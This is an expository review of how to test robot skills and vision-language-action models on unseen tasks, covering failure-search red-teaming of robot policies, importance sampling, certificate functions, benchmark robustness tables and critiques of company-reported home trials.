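If a skill fails on one task in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 tasks will probably miss the failure. A search, called falsification or red-teaming, can find it faster by using each result to choose a more difficult test. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) looks for the failure most likely to happen in use. The method also has a version that looks for cases where the tested system fails and a baseline succeeds, which rules out tasks that nothing can solve. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to an object's shape until the robot fails to handle it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits camera images, for instance by changing the background to red, and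 predicts from them whether the policy would fail, without running the robot.

Zhao and colleagues searched for simulated scenes that cause vision-language-action models to fail. Their method varies 25 numbers that describe object positions, the camera, lighting and colours. It adjusts any scene that no longer matches the instruction, then runs the policy four times in each scene. An optimiser uses the failure rates to propose the next scenes. To keep the optimiser from finding the same failure repeatedly, the method sorts scenes into categories by the policy's internal activity at the start of a rollout and rewards failures in new categories.

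The table gives the success rate of one model, π0.5, on the default tasks and on test scenes generated in three ways. It also gives the success rates of two copies of the model, one trained further on the model's own successful rollouts from the random changes and the other on those from the varied search.

| Test scenes | Original model | Trained on random changes | Trained on the varied search |
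|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 95.6% |
| Small random changes | 77.4% | 78.0% | 88.1% |
| Search for failures only | 55.0% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
| Search for varied failures | 38.0% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

The original model's failure rate on the changed scenes ranges from 23 to 62 per cent, depending on how the researchers generated them. None of these figures estimates how often it would fail in use. The researchers kept randomly changed scenes only if the model had both succeeded and failed at least once in four attempts, so even these scenes are not a random sample. This rule excludes scenes where the model never fails, while a scene where it succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of being kept.

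The comparison between the original and retrained models also favours the retrained ones. The researchers selected every changed scene because the original model had failed there, so a different model with the same overall reliability would probably do better on those scenes. The model trained on random changes did much worse than the original on the default tasks but 24 points better on the varied search. Some of that gain may come from the choice of scenes. A fairer comparison would use new scenes chosen without regard to either model's results.

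A search that finds no failures doesn't show that a skill is safe. *Adaptive Stress Testing* notes that falsification generally can't prove that none exist. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to settle on a single failure instead of exploring the rest.

A tester who knows the probability of choosing each test can correct for the selection through importance sampling. If the tester draws tasks from a distribution Q instead of P, the estimated failure rate is

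(1/n) Σᵢ failᵢ · P(τᵢ) / Q(τᵢ),

where failᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose 5 per cent of targets in use lie near the edge of a board, but the tester places half of 100 test targets there. The skill fails on 30 of the 50 edge targets and on 1 of the other 50. The raw failure rate is 31 per cent. Each edge failure gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each other failure gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The corrected estimate is (30 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/100, or 4.9 per cent.

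The single failure away from the edge contributes almost two-fifths of this estimate, so one more such failure would have raised it to 6.8 per cent. This is the main danger of importance sampling. If Q gives too little probability to an area where failures occur, a few heavily weighted results can dominate the estimate. If Q gives some failures zero probability, the estimate leaves them out. The correction also requires known probabilities, which the list of failures from an ordinary search doesn't provide.

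*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) combined a search with this kind of correction. The researchers predicted where a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid would fail by studying less robust versions of the same agents, which fail more often. This let them estimate failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives guarantees for importance sampling that hold with a limited number of samples.

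### A certificate function for a sequence of tasks

A success rate doesn't show where in a rollout the agent went wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes measuring this with a certificate function, a learned function of the state whose value should fall steadily as the agent approaches its goal. The paper uses it to compare how well different learning algorithms generalise.

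Their tasks are reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must get from a starting state to a goal region without entering an unsafe state, such as a collision. The tasks form an inductive family, a sequence in which a fixed rule turns each task into the next, so a task's only parameter is its number in the sequence, i. In one example, a car must drive past an obstacle. The car's start and goal both move one unit to the left from each task to the next, while the obstacle stays where it is.

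The certificate function C(s, i) gives a number for each state s in task i. It has to satisfy four conditions for a set of demonstration trajectories:

1. C is zero or higher at every safe state on a demonstration.
2. Until the demonstration reaches the goal, C falls by more than a fixed amount εᵢ > 0 at every step, without going below zero.
3. C is higher at the goal of each task than at the start of the next task.
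4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

Subramanian and colleagues prove that if such a function exists, every demonstration reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Suppose C is 10 at the start and falls by more than 0.5 at each step. C can't go below zero before the goal, so the trajectory has to reach the goal within 20 steps. Since C is negative at every unsafe state, the trajectory can't pass through one. Condition 3, which the proof doesn't use, is there so that the function also captures how one task leads to the next.

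The theorem applies to the demonstrations, not to an agent's behaviour on unseen tasks. A tester could apply it to an agent's trajectory on a new task by showing that the trajectory met the conditions at every step, but by then the tester would already have watched the agent reach the goal.

In practice, a neural network learns C. Subramanian and colleagues use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences. A planner, which they call an oracle, generates successful trajectories and trajectories that end in a collision for the first four or five tasks. The researchers join trajectories from successive tasks into one long sequence, so that the network also sees the change from each task to the next. The training loss has a term for each condition. For condition 2 it is

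max{0, C(sⱼ₊₁, i) + εᵢ − C(sⱼ, i)},

which is zero if C falls by at least εᵢ and grows with the size of any shortfall. A low loss doesn't ensure that the conditions hold at every state, as the theorem requires.

The researchers evaluate an agent by running it on later tasks in the sequence and calculating the percentage of states that violate a condition. If the agent hits an obstacle, every later step also counts as a violation.

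### What the violation rates showed

Subramanian and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated car, a simpler version that moves as a point, and two robot arms. The agents controlling the cars trained on five tasks and were tested on 15 unseen ones, while those controlling the arms trained on four and were tested on six. The researchers repeated each experiment 10 times.

They tested ten algorithms. Some, such as the standard reinforcement learning method PPO, had no special mechanism for generalising. Others included hindsight relabelling; VariBAD, a meta-learning method that infers the task from experience; and GenRL, an earlier method by two of the same researchers that uses the structure of inductive task families.

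In all the experiments, algorithms with lower violation rates solved more unseen tasks. GenRL and VariBAD consistently had low violation rates on tasks without obstacles, while PPO did badly throughout. Most of the methods, including those designed to generalise, failed on tasks with obstacles. In some runs, more than 90 per cent of states were violations, and the results were similarly poor in the simpler car environment.

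Violations and failures agree partly because of how the researchers counted violations. If a car crashes at step 3 of a 30-step episode, the 27 later steps automatically count as violations, so its violation rate is at least 90 per cent. In tasks with obstacles, the violation rate therefore partly reflects the crash itself. Tasks without obstacles are a better test of whether the certificate adds information.

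The violation rate can also be misleading for an individual agent. If the certificate has to fall by 0.5 per step and a slow but careful agent lowers it by 0.4, every step is a violation even if the agent reaches the goal. A violation may also come from an error in the certificate rather than in the agent, because the certificate is a learned network that has to generalise too. With five training tasks, it has no demonstrations for the next 15.

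The method might still be useful for diagnosis. A developer can use the states where violations begin to see where the agent stopped making progress, somewhat like the failure warnings that Farid and colleagues produce during a rollout. Subramanian and colleagues also hope to reduce the number of test tasks, since success counts need many to be reliable. But their experiments don't establish how many tasks are needed to rank algorithms by violation rate.

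The unseen tasks are also the next ones in a sequence, each further from the training tasks than the last, which makes them a useful test of extrapolation. But they aren't random draws from a distribution, so solving 12 of 15 doesn't support a held-out bound for a wider family of tasks.

Two assumptions limit where a tester can use the method. The dynamics must be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a gust of wind pushes a car back, the certificate's value may rise for one step, and the method counts this as a violation even if the policy responded as well as possible. The method also needs a planner that can already solve the training tasks. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good demonstrations may not be available in complex or poorly understood environments.

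## How reliable are current robot skills on unseen tasks?

Many robot skills now take their task as a sentence, such as "put the dishes in the sink". Some also accept a picture of the desired result, and Wang and colleagues' humanoid controller takes a motion to follow. A sentence leaves more room for error than a pair of coordinates, because the robot has to work out which object the user means and what counts as finished. Using sentences also makes "unseen" harder to define. A robot may have been trained on the instruction but not in that kitchen, or the reverse, and a success rate for one case is weak evidence about the other.

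### From an instruction to a movement

Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To build one, developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on recordings of robots carrying out tasks under human control. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

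log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ).

Here o_t is what the robot observes at time t (camera images and joint positions), ℓ is the instruction, and a_{t:t+H} is a chunk of consecutive actions. The model learns to give a high probability to the actions the robot took next in the recording. The instruction has the same role as the task parameters τ, but the formula contains no reward, so this is imitation learning, not reinforcement learning.

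π0.5 comes from the company Physical Intelligence and controls two-armed robots on wheels. It splits the problem into two steps:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The model first turns an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" into a subtask ℓ̂, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces one second of movement for that subtask by refining random numbers in ten steps. The same network therefore chooses the skill's parameter and executes the skill. A bad choice of subtask can spoil the result even if the movement is good. For example, Black and colleagues report that the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

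The researchers trained it entirely by imitation and related prediction tasks, and describe no reinforcement learning stage. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms and captioned web images. For the second phase, they kept only robot recordings that ended in success and weren't too long.

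### More homes in training

In the CoinRun experiments, thousands of practice levels closed the gap in performance between old levels and new ones. Collecting data from real homes is much more expensive. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well a policy for a single task worked in new environments and with new objects as its training data included more of each. Its ability to generalise roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of environments or objects had about the same proportional effect. If each doubling of environments removed 30 per cent of failures (an invented figure), a robot that fails 40 per cent of the time would need about 15 times as many environments to reach 10 per cent, and about 1,300 times as many to reach 1 per cent.

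Black and colleagues ran a similar experiment with mobile robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version of the model trained on the same number of distinct examples, so the versions differed in the variety of their data but not the amount. The robots then did four chores in mock rooms that were not in the training data: putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. The average score generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, it was similar to the score of a control version trained on data from the test rooms.

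This suggests that training in about a hundred locations, combined with the other data sources, was enough to remove most of the disadvantage of an unfamiliar room, at least for these chores. Versions trained without the other sources did significantly worse, including one trained directly in the test rooms.

The comparison with the control rests on about 40 trials of each version, 10 for each chore. If a trial could only succeed or fail, and both versions succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, a difference of up to 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The actual scores probably vary less, because they give partial credit. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for each of four dishes it picked up and another for each it put in the sink. The researchers also left out trials they had to cancel because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. A home user would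 count at least some of those as failures.

The final test took place in three real homes. All four chores were in the training data, so it tested familiar tasks in unfamiliar places. Repeating a chore ten times gives a better estimate for each home, but three homes are still very few for judging performance in homes generally.

### Thirty homes and no partial credit

In September 2026 the company Figure reported a larger test of Helix 2.5, a model that controls a humanoid robot. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and reserved for the test toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in the data for these chores. For each chore, Figure used one frozen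 version of the model, chosen without using the test results. The robot had to finish the whole chore within time limits, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The exact 95 per cent interval, computed in the same way as for a held-out test, runs from about 51.5 to 61.2 per cent. But this interval treats the trials as independent, even though an average of 14 took place in each home. If true success rates differ between homes with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval widens to roughly 49 to 63 per cent. Both intervals also assume a random sample of the homes where people would use the robot, but the trials took place in 30 rented homes in one region. The 56 per cent figure also pools three chores, so it may not hold for each of them.

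This 56 per cent is not directly comparable with scores that include partial credit. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket. If it handled each of 14 toys correctly 96 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would clear the whole room in only 56 per cent of trials, but a score based on the share of toys in the basket would average 96 per cent.

Figure pretrained the model on Index, its own collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, then fine-tuned it for the three chores using data from other places. Press accounts of the release neither describe reinforcement learning nor rule it out. When Figure trained the same network on the same chore data without Index, the network succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials. This is good evidence that the pretraining helped, because nothing else differed.

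The company also reports that errors in predicting actions fell smoothly as it repeatedly doubled the pretraining data, up to eight times the starting amount. That makes further gains plausible, but a lower prediction error does not guarantee a higher success rate in homes.

Helix 2.5 was tested in new homes with new objects, but its pretraining data included the test chores. 爱范儿 reports that no test chore made up more than 1.9 per cent of that data. The collection has more than 16 million uploaded videos, so even that share could include many examples of a chore such as folding towels.

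Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### New chores

There is less evidence about chores that a robot has never practised. Physical Intelligence presented π0.7, a model aimed at such chores, in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes it as designed to recombine skills from its training. In one test, it folded shirts with 80 per cent success on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. Its training included folding examples from other robots, so only the combination of robot and task was new. This resembles the "pick up sheep" problem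 that Oh and colleagues studied, in which the new combination was of a verb and an object.

Success can depend heavily on how the user describes the task. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that π0.7 succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts to use an air fryer without guidance and in 95 per cent when a person guided it. It could not make toast from a single command, but could when someone gave it step-by-step instructions. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company that developed π0.7, said the fault sometimes lies with the people, not the robot or the model.

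A vague instruction would confuse a person too, but a user who has to find the right wording by trial and error is no longer getting zero-shot performance. The 95 per cent figure is also for a robot and a human guide working together, with the human deciding what to do next instead of the robot. A report on such a skill should therefore state who wrote the instructions, whether they could revise them after a failure, and how much help they gave during the rollout.

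### Changing a task that the robot already solves

Researchers can test many more variations in simulation. In the popular LIBERO benchmark, a robot arm handles objects in simulated scenes, and current models succeed on more than 90 per cent of the standard tests. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that these scores are inflated because models can memorise movements and layouts from the training set. When it changed the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings, success fell to 0.0 per cent. Models kept making the grasping movement after an irrelevant item replaced the target, and their output stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or meaningless.

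*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 10,030 test tasks, each of which changes one of seven factors. The changes include moving or turning the camera, starting the robot with different joint angles, and having a language model rewrite the instruction (*See What Matters*, 2026). *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates for seven published models trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks.

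| Model | All tasks | Camera | Light | Sensor noise | Background | Layout | Wording | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| UniVLA | 42.9 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| VLA-Adapter | 44.2 | 6.1 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| MemoryVLA | 55.0 | 10.3 | 65.3 | 31.1 | 89.4 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 50.2 |
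| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 31.9 |
| MergeVLA | 72.0 | 61.7 | 92.0 | 73.7 | 93.0 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 44.8 |
| LaST₀ | 73.2 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 77.5 | 88.8 | 68.8 | 81.8 | 36.3 |

A model that copes with one kind of change may not cope with another. MemoryVLA has the best result for changed starting poses but fails about nine times in ten when the camera moves. LaST₀ handles camera changes much better but changed starting poses worse. A user who knows the camera will stay fixed might reasonably prefer MemoryVLA despite its lower total score.

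Starting poses are a weak point for every model in the table, and this matters most for chains of skills. The same paper's method raised success under camera changes from 80.2 to 88.4 per cent, but improved success for starting poses by only 0.3 points.

Another recent model, described in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), succeeded on 78.4 per cent of all the tasks. Its success rate fell steadily from 90.5 per cent at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 56.3 per cent at the hardest. The developers of LIBERO-Plus set these levels according to how often four earlier models succeeded, so the hardest level contains tasks that were hard for those models but may not be the hardest for a newer one.

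With one trial on each of 10,030 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the 78.4 per cent figure is only about 0.8 points either way. That precision applies only to the kind of variation tested, because the tasks are altered versions of a much smaller set of original tasks, not 10,030 independent samples of what a user might ask for.

The scores of zero on LIBERO-PRO and 78 per cent on LIBERO-Plus are compatible because both the models and the tests differ. LIBERO-PRO includes changes that make the movement learned in training wrong, such as replacing the target object. Many of the changes in LIBERO-Plus, such as a different light or background, leave that movement correct, so a model that has memorised the movement can still succeed if it can handle the changed image.

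### Does the robot heed the instruction?

The wording scores in the table reach 81.8 per cent, but *SimpleMemVLA* points out that this part of the benchmark measures robustness to paraphrase, since the instruction changes while the task stays the same. The scores therefore do not show that these models understand instructions. A model that ignored the words could get a perfect score if the picture alone showed which task to do.

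Training can encourage this if each scene in the data always comes with the same instruction. The model can then imitate every recording without using the instruction, much as the CoinRun agent could collect every coin by running to the right. To detect the problem, a tester has to give the robot a different task in the same scene.

In one such test, Black and colleagues put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one of them to a drawer or a sink. The target was always farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right object only about 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the results from Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), in per cent, for the full model and for versions each trained without one source of data.

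| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: right object chosen | Familiar kinds: task completed | New kinds of object: right object chosen | New kinds: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| Without web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

The full model clearly used the instruction. Its knowledge of new kinds of object, such as a funnel or safety goggles, came partly from web data, since removing that data lowered the success rate on new objects by 20 percentage points but made little difference for familiar ones. Without the recordings from fixed robot arms in other homes, the model chose the right new object only 33 per cent of the time, not far above chance.

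The full model did better with new kinds of object than with familiar ones, but novelty is unlikely to be the reason. The familiar objects appeared in two scenarios, a drawer and a sink, while the new ones appeared only in a drawer task, so the new set may have been easier. It also contained only five objects. The company's post doesn't include the number of trials, so readers can't compute uncertainty intervals for these percentages.

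### What reinforcement learning adds after imitation

A robot trained only by imitation gets no feedback on its own mistakes. If it drifts into a position that the recorded demonstrations don't cover, its errors can build up. Reinforcement learning lets the robot practise from such positions, but this takes many attempts, which are slow and expensive on a physical robot.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by imitation. It tested both on unseen tables and textures, unseen objects and containers, new phrasings, and changes in how the robot had to carry out the task. According to the summary in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning could generalise substantially better than imitation when the meaning or execution of the task changed,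 but its training required far more resources. The summary does not claim this advantage for changes in appearance.

Robots can practise inside a learned model of the world, which reduces the practice needed on a real robot. *VLA-RFT* (2025) trained a network on real recordings to predict what the camera would see after each action, then rewarded the robot's policy for predicted rollouts that resembled successful ones. After fewer than 400 fine-tuning steps, the policy did better than strong policies trained by imitation. The policy may learn to exploit errors in the predictions, so the final test has to take place outside the learned model.

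*VLRLA* (October 2026) started with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned by imitation and had it practise six tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. It recorded how the model improved during practice, then trained a new version to continue such records. The new version can adapt to a task by using the results of its earlier attempts. Average success rose by 17.6 points on the six practised tasks and by 7.3 points on six unseen ones.

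About two-fifths of the gain carried over, and performance improved on all six unseen tasks. If each task were equally likely to get better or worse, all six would improve by chance once in 64 times. But the model adapts by drawing on its experience during deployment, so this is not zero-shot performance.

Physical Intelligence also added reinforcement learning in November 2025 with π\*0.6, which it describes as a way to improve both success rates and the amount of work a robot completes in a given time. The Decoder reports that π0.7, a single general model, has since matched the versions of π\*0.6 tuned for particular tasks. This makes separate tuning for each task look less necessary, but the comparison covered practised tasks and does not show that π0.7 is equally reliable on new ones.

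### Tests outside the developer's laboratory

Developers chose the tasks, rooms and scoring rules for most of the figures above, and even an honest team tends to pick conditions it knows its robot can handle. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) tried to avoid this by spreading the evaluation over seven academic institutions. The sites used the same type of robot but were free to use different tasks and scenes. Evaluators compared seven general-purpose policies in pairs, over more than 600 episodes on real robots.

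Atreya and colleagues found that the combined results ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. But a ranking doesn't measure how often a policy succeeds, so even the top-ranked policy may fail most of the time.

Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons spread evenly would give each pair about 29. If one policy won 60 per cent of those, the 95 per cent interval for its win rate would run from about 42 to 78 per cent, which is too wide to show that it was better. Results against a shared third policy also help, but policies of similar quality would remain hard to separate. The evaluation was also not fully independent of the developers, because Karl Pertsch co-wrote both *RoboArena* and the π0.5 paper.

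Outsiders with access to a model can also test it in simulation, as Zhao and colleagues did in their red-teaming study of π0.5. For the newest models, outsiders often have few results they can compare. Exame notes that the evidence for π0.7 came from comparisons with Physical Intelligence's own earlier models, and that the company's claims are hard to check without widely accepted benchmarks. Access is becoming easier. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of a service that lets developers fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots. An outside laboratory could use it to measure success in rooms and on tasks of its own choosing. If the laboratory fine-tunes a model first, it has to keep the test rooms and tasks out of the training data, or the result won't show how the robot performs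 on unseen tasks.
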